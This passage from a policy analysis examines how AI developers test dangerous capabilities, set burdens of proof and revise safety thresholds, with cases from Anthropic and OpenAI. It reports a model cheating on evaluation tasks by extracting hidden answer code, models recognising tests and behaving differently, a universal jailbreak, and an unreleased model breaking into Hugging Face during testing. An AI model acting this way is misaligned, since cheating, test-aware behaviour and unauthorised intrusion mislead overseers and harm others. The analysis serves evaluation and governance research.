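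For very rare harms, Kaur recommends gathering other evidence instead of building ever larger benchmarks. One option is to have a skilled attacker adapt to the model and try to break it. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harm, in a test of whether harm occurs 1 time in 1,000 or half as often. Both percentages are invented, and a developer would have to estimate the real ones. It would estimate the first by running the campaign on a model it knows to be unsafe. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never report the success rate. A hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, still count as one trial.

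### Who bears the doubt

Heron got 126 of 200 laboratory questions right, or 63%. The 95% lower and upper bounds are about 57% and 69%, so the true rate could be on either side of Alder's 60% threshold. Whether Heron needs a filter depends on what Alder must prove under the rule.

| Rule | Alder must add the filter if Heron gets | With 126 right |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of danger: act only if the lower bound is above 60% | 132 or more right | No filter |
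| Plain score: act if the score is at least 60% | 120 or more right | Filter |
| Proof of safety: act unless the upper bound is below 60% | 109 or more right | Filter |

The choice of rule also changes what Alder gains from testing well. If Alder asked only 20 questions under the proof-of-danger rule, Heron would be judged dangerous only if it got at least 17 right, or 85%. A small, imprecise test would therefore help Alder release the model. Under the proof-of-safety rule, Heron would pass only if it got no more than 7 of the 20 right, so Alder would have good reason to pay for a bigger test.

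That is a strong argument for requiring proof of safety, but the rule would also lead developers to add safeguards to some models that don't need them. If a harm is rare enough, no affordable test could provide the proof, so the rule would amount to a ban unless the developer had other evidence.

How much proof to require depends on how bad each mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model fails in 1% of trials and a safe model fails half as often, the regulator needs 915 trials without a failure. If an unsafe model fails in 1 in 10,000 trials and a safe model again fails half as often, the regulator needs 92,097.

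Published frameworks and results rarely make the burden of proof explicit. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures "do not show" a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development that it can attribute to AI. A measure can fail to show a doubling because none occurred or because the measure is too imprecise to detect one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi disputes Anthropic's confidence that the later Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned a different internal model of roughly similar ability, so it doesn't directly measure Mythos 5.2. Even if it did, it would neither prove nor rule out that Anthropic had crossed a threshold of 2.

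In 2025, Anthropic came closer to requiring proof of safety for Claude Opus 4, because it judged an uplift slightly below its acceptable level too close to rule out the danger. A developer that can choose the burden of proof after seeing the result has considerable freedom, even if its threshold stays the same.

Some guidance leaves uncertainty out of the pass-or-fail decision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes confidence bounds on harm rates, but in its example an organisation accepts a system because an estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25. If that 0.18 were a failure rate measured on 50 cases, its upper confidence bound would be about 0.29, which is above the threshold.

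### How scoring choices move a result

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

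| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a framework had set a threshold at 40 hours, the model would have been below it by the first method and above it by the other two. None of the methods is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding cheats left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

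METR considered none of the three time horizon figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities, rather than on the model's measured time horizon. That conclusion may well have been correct.

The same problem had already affected GPT-5.4. Its time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR removed the successes that came from cheating, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

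Even a single developer may treat similar cases differently. Anthropic revised two scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, after discovering that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways. It marked 3 such answers wrong in the single-agent version. In the multi-agent version, it blocked the leaks and reran 11 problems, of which the model still solved 8. Both scores fell by 0.24 percentage points. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the multi-agent score would have fallen by about 0.9 points. The choice of method made little difference to a score near 87%, but it could decide a result close to a threshold.

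### When the test measures the wrong thing

A confidence bound accounts only for sampling error. Heron first scored 41%, with an upper bound of about 47%, but it reached 63% with better elicitation.

Elicitation can make a difference this large in real tests. OpenAI cites a cyber evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance with a particular setup and budget, because it is only a lower limit on what the model can do. The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the software condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. Refusals can also lower a capability score, so evaluators need to report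 how many tasks the model refused.

Trying harder to elicit a model's best performance can also introduce error. If Alder adjusted its prompts on the same 200 questions it used for the final score, some of the 63% may come from prompts that happen to suit those questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the EU, calls this one of the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends using separate questions for tuning and holding back perhaps 20% to 30% for the final test. Alder would then have only 40 to 60 questions for that test, and its margin of error would grow from about 6 percentage points to between 10 and 13.

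This mistake makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a capability test, and safer than it is in a safeguard test. If Alder retrained its filter on the 30 requests that got through and then tested it on the same 1,000 requests, the second result would overstate how well the filter blocks new ones.

Errors in the questions can also reverse a verdict. Suppose Heron had answered 118 of 200 questions correctly, or 59%, and Alder later found that 20 of the questions Heron missed had faulty answer keys or missing files. Without those 20, Heron's score would be 66%. Contamination inflates scores, because a model that saw the answers in training, or can look them up during the test, may score well without having the skill.

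Tests also become less useful over time, and Anthropic has had to replace several. NAAIMES calls a test saturated when it no longer separates high-scoring models. A safeguard test can saturate too. Once a filter blocks every request on a list, the list can't show whether the next version is better or worse.

Finally, the test has to resemble real use. Kaur compared prompts from two safety benchmarks with 9,089 ordinary user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison doesn't show whether the benchmark prompts resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. But attackers don't work through a fixed list of prompts. In another test of GPT-5.5, the UK institute found one jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and wrote software to reuse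 it automatically. Alder could infer almost nothing from its result of 8 in 1,000 about how well the filter would block such an attack.

### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness), and may then behave differently. In 2025, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming, and Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) summarise these results in *EvalDetectBench* and measure the ability more directly by asking twelve models to tell records of tests from records of real conversations. Given one of each at random, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of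 the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

A model may recognise a test when asked without acting on that recognition. The most informative recent evidence is a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. They compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether models respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

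Models in this study did worse in the test than in real use, with success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower, whereas the usual fear is that they behave better when they know they are being tested. The likely reason is that they often misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The study covered only six models and matched test cases to real ones only approximately. But if awareness of being tested can either raise or lower a result, a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin.

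Other studies find smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which models' stated awareness of being evaluated had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models noticeably changed how often they complied with requests when they thought they were being observed. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals of evaluation awareness, the model cooperated modestly more with misuse, and other results changed little, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly when Apollo gave it reason to think that high scores might block its release, although 52% of its reasoning traces showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test.

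Developers have already lost some evidence because models showed awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. The problem is probably growing. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. NAAIMES recommends that developers and evaluators report each result together with any awareness the model expresses, and warns that a model may be aware without saying so. Comparing test behavior with behavior in real use is a better check, but it requires usage records that the developer holds, some of which exist only after release.

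### What to fix before the test

Most of the disputes above come from choices a developer can make after seeing the result. Alder could remove much of that freedom by adding a measurement protocol to its clause before testing Heron.

| What to fix | Alder's protocol |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version for release, tested for capability with its safeguards off and for safeguards with them on. Further training requires a new test. |
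| Sample size | 200 new laboratory questions and 3,000 new, unrelated harmful requests. Nobody uses them for tuning, and Alder runs each test once. |
| Scoring rule | Cheating on a laboratory question counts as a right answer. Alder drops a faulty question only if experts who haven't seen Heron's answer agree. |
| Elicitation effort | Two weeks of work on prompts, a search tool and a stated computing budget. If scores are still rising at the end, Alder adds the filter regardless. |
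| Treatment of uncertainty | Proof of safety at 95%. Heron needs the filter if it gets 109 or more questions right, and the filter passes if at most 20 of the 3,000 requests get through. |

The larger sample partly benefits Alder. A filter that lets through 1 request in 200, half the permitted rate, would pass the new test about 92% of the time. With 1,000 requests and a maximum of 4 failures, the same filter would pass only 44% of the time. The limit of one run protects everyone else from a filter that passes by luck. A filter exactly at the 1% limit has about a 3% chance of passing the new test once. That chance would rise to about 30% if Alder could run the test ten times with fresh requests and keep the best result.

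Counting cheating as a right answer is cautious here because it makes Heron look more capable, and so more likely to need the filter. In a test of honesty, a cautious scorer would count cheating as a failure.

None of this is unusual in other sciences. NAAIMES regards it as best practice for evaluators to preregister their experiments, which means writing them down and approving them before starting work with the model. NIST, the American standards agency, published similar draft guidance for comment in January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, but adoption is voluntary. Published results often lack basic figures. In a preliminary review of nine documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

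A developer can update a fixed protocol between models. This matters because the main objection to fixing one is that models change quickly, and a test written for one model may be too easy, or too recognisable, for the next. When METR expanded its time-horizon tasks and changed the software that runs them, it announced the change and retested models on the new setup, so that readers could tell how much of a difference in scores came from the models and how much from the test.

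## How developers revise their thresholds and make exceptions

Alder's protocol limits what its staff can do after seeing a test result, but it doesn't stop Alder from changing the 1 in 100 limit. Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks, since they wrote the first ones before they knew much about the dangers. But a company often finds out that a threshold is badly placed just when keeping to it would cost money.

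### Time inconsistency

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when someone adopts it sincerely but will later have reason to abandon it, even if nothing unforeseen happens. Suppose that in January Alder is deciding whether to adopt its rule on the filter. It estimates a 10% chance that the rule will delay a model by ten weeks, at $20 million a week, so the expected cost is $20 million. Adopting the rule would bring customers, recruits and goodwill worth $50 million, mostly as soon as Alder makes the promise, so it adopts the rule.

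Alder finishes Heron in June, but the filter fails, and a better one will take ten weeks. Waiting will cost the full $200 million, and Alder has already had the benefit of making the promise. If it loosened the limit instead, bad publicity and resignations would cost it perhaps $80 million. Loosening the limit is $120 million cheaper, although Alder has learned nothing new about biological weapons.

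A delay before changes take effect would remove much of the temptation to loosen a limit. If a looser limit applied only after ten weeks, Alder would have the better filter by then and would gain nothing. A delay of just over six weeks would be enough, because loosening also costs Alder $80 million and the weeks left before the filter is ready would be worth less than that.

Alder could also require the consent of an independent body with no stake in the $200 million. That body must be able to refuse, since one that Alder only consults can't stop it. If Alder publishes its reasons, customers and staff can more easily tell whether it has learned something or just doesn't want to wait, and a poor excuse would probably cost it more than $80 million. A penalty for breaking the rule works more directly, and in this example any penalty above $120 million would make waiting cheaper.

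These obstacles shouldn't apply to every change. A company that discovers a new danger ought to be able to tighten a limit the same day. One sensible arrangement would let stricter limits take effect at once and apply looser ones only to models the company hasn't yet tested. Somebody would still have to decide which changes loosen a limit, and that isn't always obvious.

### Anthropic's policy, version by version

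Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Most revisions made some requirements more flexible and others stricter or clearer.

| Version | More flexible | Stricter or clearer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; reaching the autonomy threshold leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
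| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help with state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to hold models back | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
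| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower reading of the threshold for automated research; fewer staff see full reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy mostly clarified earlier wording. In version 3.3, Anthropic reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern", but did not say in its changelog whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach.

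The first major revision followed an internal review, in which Anthropic found that it had missed several requirements. It had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. It extended the deadline to six months, saying that the shorter interval encouraged rushed work. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, and three days is a small delay, but the company was assessing its own breach and relaxing a rule it had broken.

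The autonomy threshold is the clearest case of a threshold set before the developer understood the risk well. It covered models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. According to Anthropic's changelog, the company had wanted "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". It later concluded that models with the capabilities it first described wouldn't need the stronger safeguards. If that was right, a rule that Anthropic couldn't change would have required burdensome safeguards for little benefit.

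In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that a jailbreak that worked for many users was the more likely route to a biological attack. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the change eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. The revised thresholds of May and July 2026 also preceded model launches by about two weeks. These dates don't show that the launches caused the changes. A company preparing a release examines its thresholds closely and may find real mistakes as well as inconvenient requirements.

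### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. But version 2.2 of its policy left some room for exceptions, providing for interim measures if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the unconditional promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

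As they stand in version 3.4, these commitments mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it at least matches their precautions.
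- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay covers the case where a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the case that matters most. Anthropic can also go ahead when it is unsure about its competitors, because it has promised to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about them. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

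The definition of automated research therefore affects more than one threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the automated research threshold if the overall pace of progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Suppose progress from all other sources fell to 40% of its usual pace, and AI multiplied what remained by 2.5. Overall progress would be unchanged, so the model would not cross the threshold, and neither promise to delay would apply. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of an accelerating loop, and a constant pace may not lead to one. The reason is coherent, but this reading also postpones some of Anthropic's strongest remaining commitments.

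*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making commitments it could not later escape. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, because Anthropic followed its revision procedure, but many people had believed the promise was stronger than that procedure made it.

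### OpenAI's framework and its rewrite

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and called it a "living document". The second version, from April 2025, concentrates on three areas of capability (OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that mass manipulation is no longer among the critical risks.

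OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance.

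The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes four conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The public acknowledgement would at least expose the exception to criticism, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the other three conditions. None of the four requires a waiting period or an outside body's consent.

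On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework. The company said the document, which dates mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had just concluded that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

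OpenAI's first changes made its rules stricter, although one would expect a company in this situation to loosen them. It introduced monitoring that samples every token and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, which requires about 20% extra computing. It made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. Two weeks later OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework instead of waiting for a new one.

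OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by the end of November 2026. In the meantime, it described new practices in separate posts, so outsiders have to work out which of them are now commitments. OpenAI already had a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, and said that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). It is also unclear who at the company is responsible for the Preparedness Framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

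### Who can change a threshold, and how fast

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a record of the differences, on or before the day it takes effect. With the board's approval, the company could therefore publish a looser threshold and release a model under it on the same day.

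Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when it relies heavily on competitors' risks to justify going ahead, but under the policy, the board only has to consult the Trust before changing that requirement.

OpenAI gave its April 2025 announcement and the revised framework the same date, so the public had no advance notice of that change either. Google DeepMind, like the other companies in METR's comparison, describes how it will update its framework, but that description does not delay changes or give outsiders a veto.

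Developers can also depart from their plans without revising the framework. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it promises either to maintain it or to track and report noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. Risk Reports appear every three to six months, so outsiders might not hear of a temporary exception for half a year. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on what they report, but Anthropic can choose whether to disclose a confirmed, serious violation publicly.

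### Measuring risk against competitors

Several of these clauses depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Companies increasingly focus on it, according to a summary of *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* on the *Aidan Homewood* page of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. If the baseline includes competitors' models, a developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk even when the total risk is large.

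Suppose a rival called Birch has a model just like Heron. In the earlier calculation, Heron without safeguards added 0.04 successful attacks a year. An attacker needs only one such model, so if both companies released theirs without safeguards, the total would still be about 0.04. Alder could then argue that releasing Heron adds almost no risk, because attackers would otherwise use Birch's model. Birch could make the same argument. Each company's marginal risk would be near zero, but together they would add 40 times the 0.001 that Alder considers tolerable.

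If Alder and Birch both start with good safeguards, neither can use this argument, because the first to drop them would add the full 0.04. A third company could change this by releasing an unprotected model, which would give both companies an excuse to loosen their safeguards. Once both had done so, they would keep that excuse even if the third company withdrew its model, because each could still cite the other.

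OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than its competitor should help, because two companies can't both be stricter than each other, but it may not stop both from loosening their safeguards if each overestimates the other's failure rate. Suppose two companies, Birch and Alder, have filters that each let through 1% of harmful requests, and each thinks its rival's rate is twice what it really is. Birch estimates Alder's rate at 2% and loosens its own to 1.5%, believing it is still stricter. Alder estimates Birch's new rate at 3% and moves to 2.25%. After one more move each, Birch is at about 3.4% and Alder at about 5%, and both still think they are the more careful company.

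Developers lack good information about one another. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it had to decide to pause its own training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose shared capability limits that each company would cross only after showing that its safeguards are adequate. The limits could be adjusted as confidence in safety techniques grows.

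They favour measuring perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, in combination with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A shared limit would remove the excuse that competitors are less strict, but only if somebody could compare the measurements.

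Anthropic uses a different protection, disclosure. If it believes that the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has also promised to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. These disclosures would reveal the two-company problem but wouldn't prevent it.

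Marginal risk is still a legitimate consideration, because a pause by one careful company might do more harm than good if users would simply move to a more dangerous product. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants legislation to govern the pace of development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise.

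### From thresholds to arguments

Developers have also moved from fixed tests towards written arguments that a model is safe enough. Anthropic began in October 2024 by replacing tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Its main reasons were that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. In version 3.0 of its policy, it also stopped attaching fixed lists of safeguards to future capability levels, because it had found them "overly rigid".

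Its Risk Reports now cover the evidence on capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. This is a much broader question than whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under Alder's clause, a filter fails if it lets through 3% of harmful requests. In a risk report, Alder could argue that 3% is acceptable because it monitors users closely and the model helps medical researchers. Alder might be right, but readers would have no agreed way to weigh medical research against a possible attack.

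A safety case can also be more demanding than a threshold. Alder could meet a crude 1 in 100 limit with a thousand variations on 40 requests, but a good safety case would have to explain why those requests represent real attacks. Flexible plans can still contain firm targets. In February 2026, Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals set a target of building, by January 2027, an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording beside the company's account of how it met the goal in October, so readers can compare the two, although Anthropic made the assessment itself.

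OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complications that are hard to predict. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

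Critics mainly object that the company being judged now writes the test. thezvi describes flexibility as the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's new policy, and GovAI notes that the policy's reports and roadmap still largely rely on self-reporting. Developers also wrote the old thresholds, but they did so before they had the results. A company that writes its argument after testing knows which conclusion would let it release the model.

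A developer could restore some of that discipline by stating in advance what would make its safety case fail, such as an outside team finding a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests. OpenAI's plan to require documentation during training may also help, because a developer usually loses less by stopping an unfinished run than by holding back a finished model.

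## Whether published thresholds have changed release decisions

A delayed release doesn't by itself show that a threshold binds. Alder might hold Heron back because the filter failed, but it might also be short of servers. Nor does a punctual release show that the threshold was idle, since Alder may have built a good filter months earlier to be ready for it. To credit a decision to a published threshold, an outsider needs to establish three things:

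- The developer published the threshold before it tested the model.
- The result reached the threshold, or came too close for the developer to rule it out.
- The developer then changed the release as its framework required.

If Alder first mentions its 60% threshold on the day it reports Heron's score of 63%, it could have picked the threshold to suit the result. If Heron scores 30%, Alder can release it without a filter, and nobody learns whether the company would have respected its threshold. Alder breaches its framework if Heron scores 63% and the company releases it without a filter. Alder might also delay the release for a reason its framework doesn't mention, which may be wise but doesn't show that the framework caused the delay.

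A case that meets all three conditions still doesn't prove that the threshold changed the decision, because Alder might have installed the filter anyway for fear of lawsuits or bad press. The evidence is stronger when the change is expensive and the company has no other reason to make it, but none of the main cases has both features.

| Model | Threshold public beforehand? | Result reached it, or too close to rule out? | Release changed as required? |
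|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | In words, but not the number | Too close to rule out | Yes, stronger protections |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes, in words | Treated as reaching it | Disputed |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, in words | Yes | Largely, by OpenAI's own judgement |
| GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2, autumn 2026 | Yes, in words | Yes | Safeguards at launch, again by OpenAI's own judgement |
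| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | None that OpenAI has identified | Fell short of an internal standard | Held back, but under no known clause |

### Claude Opus 4 and later Anthropic models

Claude Opus 4 comes close to being a case where a published threshold changed a release decision. Anthropic's policy already described the threshold in words, and after the trial of weapon plans, the company decided it couldn't rule out the danger. It released the model with the stronger protections against misuse and theft that the policy required at that threshold. An if-then commitment requires no delay when safeguards are ready in time, so a working threshold may often lead to stronger protections without delaying a release.

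The measured uplift of 2.53 passed, since it was below Anthropic's acceptable level of 2.8. Anthropic acted anyway, mainly because it read its verbal threshold cautiously. A company in more of a hurry could have cited the same result as a reason to do nothing.

Later Anthropic models are harder to judge. By Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, automated tests had saturated, and Anthropic relied more on its staff's judgement to decide whether the model could automate AI research. Outsiders can't repeat a discussion among employees the way they can compare 63% with 60%. Critics could at least examine some of the reasoning in Anthropic's separate report on sabotage.

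According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 didn't reach the threshold for automated research, so outsiders can learn little from its release about whether the company would have held back a model that did.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In the case described in the LessWrong post on warning levels, a model reached only CB-1, but Anthropic added protections against both kinds of weapons. Only the CB-1 protections meet the test for constraint, because the CB-2 protections were voluntary and Anthropic could withdraw them without breaking any published rule.

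### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High level

OpenAI's framework has two levels in each area of risk, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports an early use of the High level. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, the company described the safeguards, outside expertise and security controls it was adding. Thresholds are meant to prompt this sort of preparation, though it is difficult to tell how much of it OpenAI would have done anyway.

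In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. A watchdog group claimed that the release breached OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI denied. Neither disputed that the threshold was public or that OpenAI was treating the model as High, but they disagreed about what the framework required at that level.

When a framework states its safeguards in general terms, a critic and a company can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its release was a breach. Better testing can't settle that dispute. If the framework instead required a filter to let through no more than 1 in 100 harmful requests, and Alder released Heron with a filter that let through 30 of 1,000, everyone could see that Alder had broken the limit.

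### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework already defined Critical cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

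| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical, and paused work on Astra that lacked stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
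| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days |

OpenAI had strong evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. All 20 were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. No particular score makes a model Critical, so OpenAI had to judge the evidence as a whole.

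It is harder to tell how much of the slowdown came from the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the preliminary findings on Astra and a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The two-week pause was meant to harden the training systems, so it looks mainly like a response to the break-in. Other measures are easier to trace to the threshold. On 7 August, after concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for every use of Astra with tools, not only in training and evaluation. It also applied its strictest security controls to all work involving the model.

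News reports at the time treated the framework as a cause of the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

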